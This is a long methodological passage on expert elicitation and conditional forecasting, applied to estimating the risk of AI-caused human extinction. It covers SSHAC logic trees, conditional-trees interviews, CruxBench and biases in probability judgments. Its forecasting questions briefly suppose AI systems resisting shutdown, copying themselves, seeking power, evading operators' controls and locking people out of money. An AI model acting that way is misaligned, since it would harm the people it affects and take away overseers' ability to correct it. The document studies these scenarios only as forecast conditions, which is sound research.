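Budnitz and colleagues were the seven members of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up in 1993. They concluded that differences between hazard studies came mainly from procedure. They proposed four levels of study, so that sponsors could spend more effort on more contentious issues:

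1. One analyst reviews the literature and estimates the range of views among informed scientists.
2. The analyst also contacts the people who hold the competing views.
3. The analyst brings those people together to debate.
4. A facilitator runs a panel of experts, who judge all the competing views, and takes responsibility for combining the panel's judgments.

At the fourth level, the facilitator chooses the issues and the experts, meets with the panel to refine the questions, and trains the experts to give probabilities. The experts examine the data and hear proponents defend particular models. Each expert then gives estimates in a private interview, and the panel discusses the estimates and can revise them. Finally, the facilitator combines and documents the answers.

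Panel members must weigh every credible theory, not just argue for their own, and the facilitator can remove anyone who refuses. They also answer each question twice, first giving their own view and then estimating what the whole scientific community would believe if all its members had seen the same evidence and joined the same discussions.

The committee tried this approach in two workshops on ground motion. The experts disagreed when asked which single model they would use, but their answers were remarkably similar when they could divide their weight among the models. Forcing each person to choose one model had exaggerated the disagreement.

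The committee wanted to represent the whole expert community so that one panelist with an extreme view would not have too much influence. In a past study, one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on a twelve-step scale would occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that view a weight of 1/5. If the expert admits that only one specialist in a hundred would agree, Budnitz and colleagues suggest a weight of 1/100. This stops the choice of panel from determining the result, but it also gives a rare view little weight even when it is correct.

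Analysts can keep the remaining disagreement in a logic tree. Each fork stands for a disputed input, such as the choice of ground-motion model, and each branch stands for one answer, with a weight. The analyst calculates the hazard along every path and multiplies the weights along a path to get its probability. Anyone can then fix one fork at a single answer and rerun the calculation to see how much the spread in hazard estimates shrinks.

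### Morgan's case for separate distributions

*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) discusses when elicitation makes sense and how to do it well. Morgan has long argued against routinely combining the judgments of experts who hold different theories of how the world works. He would rather run the analysis once for each expert and see whether the conclusion changes. The disagreement matters to the decision only if the conclusion changes, and in that case the decision-makers need to know that their choice depends on which expert they believe.

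When Morgan and David Keith questioned sixteen climate scientists in the 1990s about how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, most gave wide ranges, but one gave a narrow range close to zero. An average would have hidden this scientist's disagreement with the rest. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory had once worked in the way Morgan recommends. Its *Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1980) kept each expert's assumptions and the resulting hazard estimate separate so that reviewers could inspect them.

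Morgan's argument applies strongly to AI. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median was 20% and the skeptical group's was 0.12%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%, a sixfold difference. A reader could not tell from either result that there were two camps. The drawback of reporting the medians separately is that a policymaker still has to decide how much to trust each camp.

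### What carries over to AI catastrophe

Cooke's weights are the hardest to apply to AI catastrophe because nobody can test forecasters on past cases. Organisers could use questions about next year's AI capabilities instead, but the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about those, so the two groups might get similar weights. Even if one group scored much better, skill at predicting AI capabilities might not carry over to predicting how governments and AI systems would behave in an unprecedented crisis. The weights would be more useful for measurable early steps in a forecast, such as how quickly the cost of running a given AI system will fall.

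The lack of a frequency record also limits what an interviewer can do. Livermore could show its experts 30 to 40 years of instrument readings and about 300 years of historical earthquakes, and use an accepted formula to relate small earthquakes to large ones. Researchers can count incidents in which AI systems evade their operators' controls, but they have no accepted formula for converting that count into a probability of human extinction. Morgan recognises that on some topics nobody has the knowledge to make informed predictions. The date of an AI catastrophe may be one of them, even if experts can judge some of the steps that would lead to it.

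Both earthquake studies divided the problem into similar parts, so the investigators could put one study's inputs into the other's calculation, or remove one expert and see what changed. AI researchers mostly lack this advantage, because concerned and skeptical forecasters often disagree about which steps belong in the calculation. To repeat the exercise, the forecasters would first need a shared structure broad enough for both views, such as a Bayesian network whose probability tables each side fills in.

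But the investigators' way of questioning experts doesn't require a record of past disasters. An interviewer can show forecasters what their answers imply, and can ask them to divide their confidence among several theories, as the SSHAC committee did. A skeptic might estimate the risk at 0.12% and also accept that the concerned group's 20% could be right. To be consistent, the skeptic can give the concerned group at most a 0.6% chance of being right, because 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%, even if the risk is otherwise zero. A skeptic who would put that chance at 5% should give an overall estimate of at least 1%. Some of the gap between the groups may come from how much people allow for being wrong, as it did in the Livermore study, where the experts' ranges changed far more than their preferred values.

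SSHAC's rule against panel members who only defend their own theory would be harder to follow in the AI debate, because the people who know each side's case best are often its advocates. An adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their views, gives those advocates a direct role. The table below lists the purpose each protocol suits best.

| Purpose | Protocol | What happens to disagreement | Main difficulty with AI catastrophe |
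|---|---|---|---|
| Collect views from many experts who cannot meet | Delphi | The coordinator reports a median, often with the spread | The median can hide two opposed camps |
| Give a decision-maker one distribution with reasons | SHELF | Experts agree on what an impartial observer would believe | The camps may disagree about what that observer would believe |
| Clear up misunderstandings and get revised private forecasts | IDEA | The coordinator averages the second estimates | The average depends heavily on who takes part and on the formula |
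| Forecast measurable quantities that resemble past ones | Classical model | Experts who did better on test questions get more weight | Nobody has test questions about comparable catastrophes |
| Find which disputed inputs drive a risk estimate | SSHAC with a logic tree | Competing views remain as weighted branches | The camps do not yet share a model |
| Learn whether a decision depends on whom one believes | Morgan's separate distributions | Each expert's view stays separate | Someone must still decide how much to trust each expert |

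## Finding the questions that might explain the disagreement

People have to think of conditions before they can compare conditional forecasts. Many events might change a person's mind about AI, and the first ones that occur to people may not be the most useful. McCaslin and colleagues developed the conditional trees method to find useful ones between May 2022 and October 2023. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, then turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions. These questions were candidate cruxes, since nobody had yet measured whether the answers would change anyone's forecast.

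### The interview

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that links events at successive dates to a final outcome. The interviewer explains this to one expert at a time, and in about an hour they build a tree together:

1. The expert estimates U, here the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and names the main forces that could raise or lower it.
2. The interviewer asks what could happen by an early date, such as 2030, that would raise this estimate the most. The expert brainstorms for five to ten minutes, keeping to events that are at least 10% likely.
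3. The interviewer reads the ideas back, and the expert picks the best one or joins several with "and" or "or".
4. The expert estimates U again, supposing that the chosen event has happened. The interviewer adds the event and the new estimate to a diagram that both can see.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, usually following a single path of growing danger.

On average, the chosen event nearly doubled the expert's estimate. The 10% rule was meant to exclude events that would be alarming but will almost certainly never happen. Experts still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their interview method encouraged this.

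They also regret not asking how likely each chosen event was, because without P(C) an interviewer can't tell how much an expert would learn if the event didn't happen. Suppose an expert's estimate would rise from 10% to 20% if the event happened. If the event has a 10% chance, the estimate would fall only to 8.9% if it didn't happen. If the event has a 40% chance, the estimate would fall to 3.3%, so the expert would learn a lot either way.

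The choice of interviewees also limited the results. McCaslin and colleagues wanted a mix of high and low risk estimates, but they found experts through their funder and their own networks. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The team included three superforecasters to represent the lower estimates. Most of the candidate cruxes therefore came from people who were already worried, and a skeptic might have thought of different ones.

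### Turning an idea into a question

An idea such as "major progress in understanding AI systems" is too vague to forecast, because two people could look at the same events and disagree about whether it had happened. Operationalisation turns the idea into a question with dates, thresholds and a rule for deciding the answer. A separate team did this work after the interviews, since few of the experts had much practice at it.

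For each idea, a writer drafted several versions and considered how well each captured what the expert had meant, how the answer could come out "yes" or "no" for the wrong reason, and how hard the question would be to judge and to understand. If the answer would otherwise be almost certain, the team could move a threshold or drop a condition. A near-certain event is a poor warning because it can't raise someone's estimate of U by much when it happens. If their estimate is 10% and they think the event is 95% likely, the event can raise the estimate to at most about 10.5% (10% divided by 0.95).

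One of the 75 questions shows how a good idea can become useless at this stage. The expert wanted to know whether AI systems would help to develop AI systems, or would start using AI tools to expand their own capabilities. This is close to what Klainerman doubts when he argues that AI is far from improving itself. As an example of such a capability, the expert suggested AI-written review articles replacing those by human academics. The final question asks whether at least two of these three things will happen by 2026:

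- Journals in the top half by impact factor have published at least three review articles that AI systems generated on their own.
- At least three apps that AI systems wrote on their own are in commercial use.
- In a survey of the authors of the most cited mechanical engineering articles of 2025, more than 70% say they could not do their current research without AI.

None of the three conditions is about AI research. Three apps is a very low threshold, so the answer probably depends on the other two conditions. But nobody can be sure that an AI wrote a review article alone unless the people who submitted it admit it, and someone would have to run the survey of engineers. The answer could be "yes" because of three simple apps and three mediocre reviews, while people still did all the work of improving AI, or "no" because nobody ran the survey, even if AI systems were doing most of a laboratory's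 research. In either case, someone whose estimate depends on whether AI can improve itself would have little reason to change it. A better question would be whether an independent evaluator will find, by a given date, that AI systems have at least doubled the speed of a leading laboratory's research.

Dropping a condition can also make it unclear whether an answer should raise or lower people's estimates of the risk. Another expert imagined AI systems locking many people out of an important part of life, for example by blacklisting them, followed by an inadequate response from society. The final question has detailed thresholds for the first part, such as AI systems keeping 1% of a country's population from their money for a year, but leaves out society's response. The experts who rated the question thought such an event would nearly double the risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute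 posted a summary of the study online, a reader objected that a warning like this might reduce the risk by making governments take AI more seriously, a possibility that the original condition of an inadequate response would have ruled out.

The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that those experts might not expect this kind of event to provoke a useful reaction. It also said that the concerned group in the 2023 study, which included many of the same people, would have lowered its estimate after a series of warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. So worried experts may raise or lower their estimates after a disaster depending on how the question describes it.

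### How the questions scored

To find out which questions mattered, McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters to rate them. All eight were skeptics who had taken part in the 2023 study. They first spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick ratings, along with rankings by five colleagues who stood in for concerned experts, to choose a smaller set. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. In the end they rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting websites.

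The score is based on the value of information, which is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change a person's belief about U, given how likely each answer is. McCaslin and colleagues report it as a percentage of the maximum, so a question whose answer would settle U scores 100%.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones (p = .025, so a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in forty if the two sets were equally informative). Among questions resolving later, the interview questions scored eleven times as high, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. The table shows the top five of each kind.

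| Question | Origin | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050, which nobody intended, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | Interview | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work by 2030 | Interview | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interview | 1.68% |
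| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 after it seeks power | Interview | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts judge that an extinction-level pathogen is possible and fairly cheap to make | Interview | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Platform | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% |
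| Emulating a human brain is the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence | Platform | 0.23% |
| An AI matches graduate students in a broad written test before 2040 | Platform | 0.14% |
| The United States limits how much computing power anyone may have before 2050 | Platform | 0.13% |

On average, even the top question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, and one person's unusually high score raised that average. Popular questions about whether a language model would beat a top chess player or whether an AI would make a full-length film scored 0.00%.

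The platforms also had relatively few questions about some of the experts' main concerns. Questions about alignment made up 20% of the interview set but 12% of a larger set of platform questions. For questions about harms from AI, the shares were 20% and 7%. Nearly half of the platform questions were about the speed of AI progress and investment. One of the researchers compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the platform questions and judged that the questions mostly or completely covered only two of them. The largest gaps concerned power-seeking AI systems and developers' attitudes to safety work.

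Popular questions were a weak baseline for judging the interviews. They are often interesting in themselves, but their writers weren't trying to find events that would change anyone's view of extinction. The result is evidence that deliberately looking for informative questions helps, but not that expert interviews are the best way to find them. Platforms might find equally informative questions if they offered their users a prize for them, as McCaslin and colleagues did for their interviewees.

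### How far to trust the scores

With so few raters, one person could determine a question's rank. The question about people losing access to money, voting and other services averaged 3.55% because one superforecaster's answers gave it a score of 25%. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their 0.1% estimate therefore came from futures in which the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). Without that person, the average falls to about 0.5%. No two questions had a statistically significant difference in score, so their order in the table is uncertain.

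The one-minute ratings were a poor filter. For questions resolving by 2030, they had almost no correlation (0.03) with the ratings the same people gave two months later, when they spent 20 minutes on each question. The question about deep learning revenue scored zero on everyone's quick answers but came second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. One person's score for the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2%, perhaps partly because its wording had changed. The quick ratings worked better for questions resolving later, though mainly for the two that scored highest. The filter may have rejected some questions that were better than the ones it kept.

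The raters' skepticism is a more serious problem for anyone trying to explain the disagreement. Eleven concerned experts also rated some of the questions. They gave their highest average rating, 14.7%, to the question of whether the world would still have no aligned AI system of human-level generality by 2070. The superforecasters gave it 0.37%. The experts gave 4.19% to the platform question about an AI matching graduate students, which ranked third of the 13 questions they rated. Only four experts answered it, but this suggests that the interview questions' advantage might be much smaller among worried people. Of the other popular questions in the comparison, the experts rated only the one about the Turing test.

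The experts also found later questions far more informative, with an average of 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 and 0.63% for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). This fits Irving's expectation that the fundamental disputes about AI will not be resolved until it is too late. If the experts are right about what would change their minds, most of the events McCaslin and colleagues asked about for this decade will have little effect on their views.

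The method also took a lot of work, with 24 interviews to conduct, 75 questions to write and a long series of forecasts to collect. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and suggest that language models could do some of the work.

### Language models as a source of cruxes

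*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight language models can find cruxes for 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability of an event. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a crux that should resolve within a period of up to 30 days. Another model searched the news to find out whether and when the crux had resolved. Dai and colleagues then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with its average in the 24 hours after, and measured the change in bits, a unit of information. If the price starts at 50%, a move to 57.5% scores about 0.016 bits.

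The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Choosing a moment at random scored 0.007, and using hindsight to choose the moment of the largest price change scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than a random moment. Nobody could reach the hindsight score, because some price changes are noise or come from events that nobody could foresee. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so current models can probably do better.

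Small differences in wording had large effects on a crux's score. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When the police arrested two suspects, the market rose from about 24% to 43%, and the first crux scored 0.135 bits. Prosecutors brought charges four days later, when the price already reflected the arrests, so the second crux scored only 0.002 bits. When two models proposed closely similar cruxes that both included a number, the numbers differed 84% of the time.

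Dai and colleagues can't separate a crux's effect from the effect of other news that day. Their test also wouldn't work for human extinction. A bet that pays out only after everyone is dead is worthless to its owner, so its price wouldn't reflect what traders believe. Researchers who study extinction have to rely on what people say would change their minds.

### Whether forecasters know their own cruxes

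In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. They had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, using scouting reports on the two teams. They also gave the model all the reports for a game and asked it to predict the factual questions on which its forecasts would take different sides. Finally, they had it compare the finished forecasts two at a time and list the questions that had divided them. They define a crux as a factual question on which forecasts take different sides and whose answer might have changed the conclusion, so nobody can identify one from a single forecast.

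They then grouped the predicted and actual cruxes by meaning. On average, 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds. When they kept the same groups but shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random, the figure was 39.2%. They repeated the test on 15 events from Metaculus and got 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might be a crux. One of the questions that actually divided its forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

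The random shuffle is a demanding standard. About half of the cruxes labelled "predicted" after a shuffle are actual ones, so a model would match the shuffled figure only if its predictions were as good as a random sample of the actual cruxes. Doing worse than the shuffle shows that the models' predicted cruxes differed from their actual ones, but it doesn't show that the predictions were useless or worse than guessing.

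Reber and colleagues found the same gap with three other families of models. Asking for more specific predictions shrank the gap by about a third but did not increase the overlap. Models were at best slightly better at predicting the cruxes in their own forecasts than those in another model's, so they seem to have had little special insight into their own reasoning. Extracting the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better than asking in advance, but for the basketball games it still missed most of them. Most of the models were small, however, and Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so we don't know whether the missed ones were important.

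The conditional trees interviews relied on experts to examine their own reasoning and name, within a few minutes, the events that would change their minds. The models did this badly. If people are no better at it, interviews will still produce plausible ideas but miss many of the points on which forecasters differ. The superforecasters' one-minute ratings are some direct evidence that people have this problem too, since their first impressions of which 2030 questions mattered did not predict their own later answers.

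The cruxes people name would therefore be a sensible first list. Researchers could add to it by collecting written explanations from both camps, comparing them in pairs, and noting each factual claim on which they differ. They could then ask everyone for conditional forecasts on the whole list, including the cruxes that only the other side suggested. The list could be long (participants in the 2023 study came up with about 250 ideas), so researchers would still need a better filter than one-minute ratings.

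We can't infer from the results for models how well people know their own cruxes. Reber and colleagues didn't test any people, and one model's repeated forecasts differ partly because it generates text with some randomness. Hubinger and Klainerman, by contrast, hold lasting views and can think about an objection for months.

Reber and colleagues also leave out any question on which all the forecasts agree. If all nine forecasts assumed that a star player was fit, his fitness would not count as a crux, even though news of an injury might change every forecast. Similarly, an expert may be right that discovering a dangerous AI system would greatly raise their estimate, but the discovery would not count as a crux if everyone agreed on how likely it was. Interviews may be better at finding events that would change one person's mind than events that explain why two people disagree.

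## Asking for conditional probabilities and catching errors

Once researchers have a list of candidate cruxes, they can ask people how the answer to each would change their estimate of U. In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 "conditional on this question resolving positively (by 2030)", which people can read in two ways. Psychologists have also found that people, including experts, make several errors when they answer such questions, and some of these errors are visible in the numbers.

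### What C would cause and what it would reveal

Let C be the passage of a strict AI safety law by 2030. One forecaster might read the question causally, comparing two worlds that differ only in whether they have the law, and ask how much safer the law makes its world. Another might read it evidentially and ask what they would conclude on learning that the law had passed. The evidential reading counts both the law's effects and what its passage reveals. Governments seldom pass strict laws for no reason, so its passage might mean that AI systems had already done something alarming. The formula for P(U|C) gives the evidential answer.

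The two readings can point in opposite directions. In this invented example, the danger depends on whether warning signs appear before 2030:

| | Warning signs appear | No warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe without the law | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the law | 20% | 2.5% |

The law halves the risk whether or not there are warning signs, but legislators pass it mostly when there are. In 1,000 such futures, it passes in 240 of the 300 with warning signs and 70 of the 700 without. Warning signs therefore appear in 77% of the futures with the law and only 9% of those without it, so the chance of catastrophe is 16% if the law passes and 8% if it doesn't. Someone who read those two numbers causally would think the law doubles the risk. If a coin toss decided whether the law passed, the chance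 of catastrophe would be 7.75% with the law and 15.5% without it.

Rosenberg and colleagues believe, based on participants' written reasons, that most gave evidential answers. The researchers therefore avoid claiming that participants thought any particular event would be good or bad in itself. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 18% if a given AI regulation passed and 28% if it didn't. The skeptics' medians were 0.10% and 0.14%. Both groups would find news of the regulation passing mildly reassuring, but these differences don't measure how much regulation helps. They could understate the benefit if regulation usually follows alarming events, or overstate it if a government that can pass good regulation is also likely to handle other dangers well.

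The same caution applies to an enforced international pause in AI development lasting at least six months. The concerned group's median was 9% with a pause and 22% without one. A pause would also be evidence that rival governments can cooperate on AI, and the lower forecast might come mostly from that. A campaigner who cited these medians as experts' opinion that a pause would more than halve the risk could therefore be misreading them.

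The answer to a question about a distant date can also complicate matters by revealing that humanity has survived until then. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. One concerned participant would lower their estimate to about 25% on learning that humanity had lived through such a year. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of extinction by 2100 and thinks half of that risk falls before 2070. If people are still alive in 2070, the remaining risk is 10% divided by 90%, or about 11%. Any event in 2070 that requires a surviving civilisation will tend to look reassuring for this reason alone. A researcher can correct for this by also asking what people would believe if they knew only that no catastrophe had happened by 2070.

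Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. Traders bet on U and get their money back if C doesn't happen, so the price reflects what they expect in the futures where C happens. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments use such markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. In the example above, well-informed traders would put the risk at 16% with the law and 8% without it, and a government that followed the prices would reject a law that halves the risk. The distortion would shrink if legislators knew nothing that traders didn't, or if a lottery decided whether some laws passed.

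### Picturing different versions of the same event

People who read a question the same way may still picture different events, a point Rosenberg and colleagues credit to Alex Lawsen. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture a laboratory demonstration that meets the criteria only technically.

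Suppose both forecasters would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% after the first kind of event and 2% after the second. The worried forecaster thinks a "yes" would have an 80% chance of coming from the first kind, so their P(U|C) is 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 2% = 24.4%. The skeptic puts that chance at only 5%, so theirs is 3.4%. Their estimates differ because they disagree about which kind of event is likely to happen, not about how much risk would follow from either kind.

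Something like this happened with the question of whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics who thought a "yes" relatively likely tended to think that weak demonstrations could meet the criteria. One of them could imagine the conditions being met "in an underwhelming way". Another expected evaluators to push a system into such behaviour under artificial conditions, and thought a system was far less likely to do it unprompted in the real world. Stricter wording can narrow the range of events that would count as a "yes", but it can't reduce the range to one. A researcher can also ask people which of these events they have in mind and how likely they think each is.

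### Getting the direction of a condition wrong

The probability of a disease given a positive test is different from the probability of a positive test given the disease, but doctors often confuse them. In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (1982), David Eddy described asking physicians about a patient who had a 1% chance of breast cancer before her X-ray and then tested positive. The test detects 79.2% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy patients. About 95 out of 100 physicians in his informal sample put the patient's chance of cancer at around 75%, which is close to the test's detection rate. The correct answer is 7.7%. Of 1,000 such patients, 10 have cancer and about 8 of these test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 who are healthy.

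The problem has persisted. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals a similar question, and 11 answered correctly. When Manrai and colleagues repeated it in Boston in 2014, 14 of 61 did. Writing the question as counts of people helps, but most people still answer incorrectly. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs found that about 4% of people solved such problems when the numbers were probabilities and about 24% when they were counts.

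A forecaster can confuse the chance of a warning sign given an AI catastrophe with the chance of a catastrophe given the warning sign. Suppose they start with a 3% chance of catastrophe. They think evaluators would catch a system evading shutdown beforehand in 90% of the futures with a catastrophe, and would also catch one in 30% of the futures without a catastrophe. Out of 1,000 futures, evaluators would catch such a system in 27 of the 30 with a catastrophe and 291 of the 970 without one. The risk of catastrophe after the finding is therefore 27 out of 318, or about 8.5%, rather than 90%.

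People also find it easier to reason from causes to effects than from effects to causes. In *Causal Schemas in Judgments under Uncertainty* (1980), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 165 people which was more likely, that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equally likely if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, but only 75 people answered that they were. Of the rest, 69 said the first was more likely and 21 said the second.

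Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems closely resembles the AI regulation example. They asked people about a man named Peter, who might install a burglar alarm in the next year and whose house might also be burgled. A large majority thought that Peter was more likely to install an alarm if his house was burgled than if it wasn't, but also that his house was less likely to be burgled if he installed one. These answers contradict each other. If alarms are more common among people whose houses are burgled, then burglaries must be more common among people with alarms. When people thought about the burglary, they considered only that alarms deter burglars and overlooked that burglaries lead to alarms, even though they noticed this when thinking about the alarm.

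A forecaster asked about an AI law may likewise think only of how it reduces risk. The researcher can check for this by asking whether the law is more likely to pass in futures that end in catastrophe or in futures that don't. In the example above, it passes in 47% of the futures with a catastrophe and 29% of those without, so learning that it passed must raise the estimate of risk. A forecaster who agrees with those figures but says that learning this would lower their estimate has given contradictory answers.

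### Imagining an outcome and adding detail

To answer a conditional question, a person has to temporarily suppose that the condition is true. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in which people who imagined an outcome, or explained how it might happen, usually came to think it more likely. Koehler argued that treating a hypothesis as true, even temporarily, changes how people see the problem and search for evidence, and that the effect lasts afterward.

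Imagining something can also change what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) gave some householders information about cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. When a cable company later offered both groups the service, about 47% of those who had imagined it subscribed, compared with about 20% of those given information.

One skeptic in the 2023 study complained that the concerned group had a "far easier time envisioning" catastrophe than harmless futures. Koehler's review partly supports this complaint, since specialists in AI risk may have spent years working out how a catastrophe could happen. But skeptics may have had as much practice explaining why predicted disasters don't happen, so the same effect could have lowered their estimates. Researchers can reduce the effect by asking for P(U) and P(C) before asking anyone to imagine C, and by having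 everyone also explain how the opposite outcome could happen.

In the conjunction fallacy, adding detail to a story makes it seem more likely, even though it can only make the story less likely. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), students read about Linda, a bright woman who had been deeply concerned with social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

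Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Forecasts of AI catastrophe involve similarly small probabilities and vivid stories.

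### Splitting an event into parts

In a related effect, people's estimates for the parts of an event can add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Tversky and Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain this. According to the theory, people judge how likely a description is to be true by how much evidence for it comes to mind, and a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. In one of their experiments, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths in the United States came from natural causes. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

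Experts show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 52 physicians the details of a hospital patient. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of discharge, living for one to ten years, or living longer. The patient could have only one of these outcomes, but the average probabilities added up to 164%.

A researcher who asks separately about AI-designed diseases, AI-controlled weapons and accidents may get a higher total than one who asks only about catastrophe. Listing several harmful outcomes and only one good one may also raise the total for harm. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people start by dividing probability equally among the options they see, then adjust too little, which they call partition dependence. Someone given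 the options "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" starts from a 50% chance of catastrophe, while someone given five outcomes, one of them catastrophe, starts from 20%. They found that people who knew more about a subject showed less of the effect, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed some.

What a list leaves out matters as well. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. "All other problems" received about 8% when the list was full. When the researchers removed several major causes, it should have risen to about 47% but reached only 14%. A forecaster who works from a short list of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe may underestimate the ways that nobody has listed. (Breaking a catastrophe into steps that must all happen, and multiplying their probabilities, raises separate problems.)

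Trained forecasters probably make fewer of these errors. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test that asked some forecasters for the chance that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months, and others for the chance that it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, as if the extra time hardly mattered. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. In *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues found that superforecasters matched or outperformed other forecasters and students on laboratory tests of coherence. Neither result shows how well superforecasters estimate a risk below 1% or a risk conditional on an unprecedented event.

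### How the answer scale changes the answer

The largest known effect comes from the answer scale. Ezra Karger, a researcher on the 2023 study, describes it in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed several hundred members of the public. Williams notes that they were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. Their median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

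The researchers then asked the same people again after showing them eight to ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities. The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which was 600,000 times lower than before. By comparison, the concerned group's median in 2023 was 167 times the skeptics'.

The public's second answers aren't necessarily better than their first. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained, perhaps meaning only that extinction was very unlikely. Asking for percentages can instead produce answers that are too high, because people seldom use figures below 1% in everyday life. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the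 chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

The experiment changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which had the larger effect. One thought the odds format was mainly responsible, because people associate odds like "1 in a million" with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another expected the low-probability examples to matter more. To test this, researchers could try each scale with and without the examples, using a different group for each of the four combinations.

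Nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger discussed it in 2024. In the same comments, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, since most of the experts already had views about the risks and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but as a reader replied, even a much smaller, thousandfold change would transform superforecasters' estimates of the risk. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) cites the survey as a reason to look closely at the wording of the institute's later questions about AI progress.

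The scale seems to have affected some skeptics' forecasts in 2023. One said they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0% and using so many digits. Another entered one in ten million when they meant one in a million, and Rosenberg and colleagues' table lists that original entry as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion. A tenfold difference between two skeptics' forecasts may mean very little when people have to count zeros to enter them.

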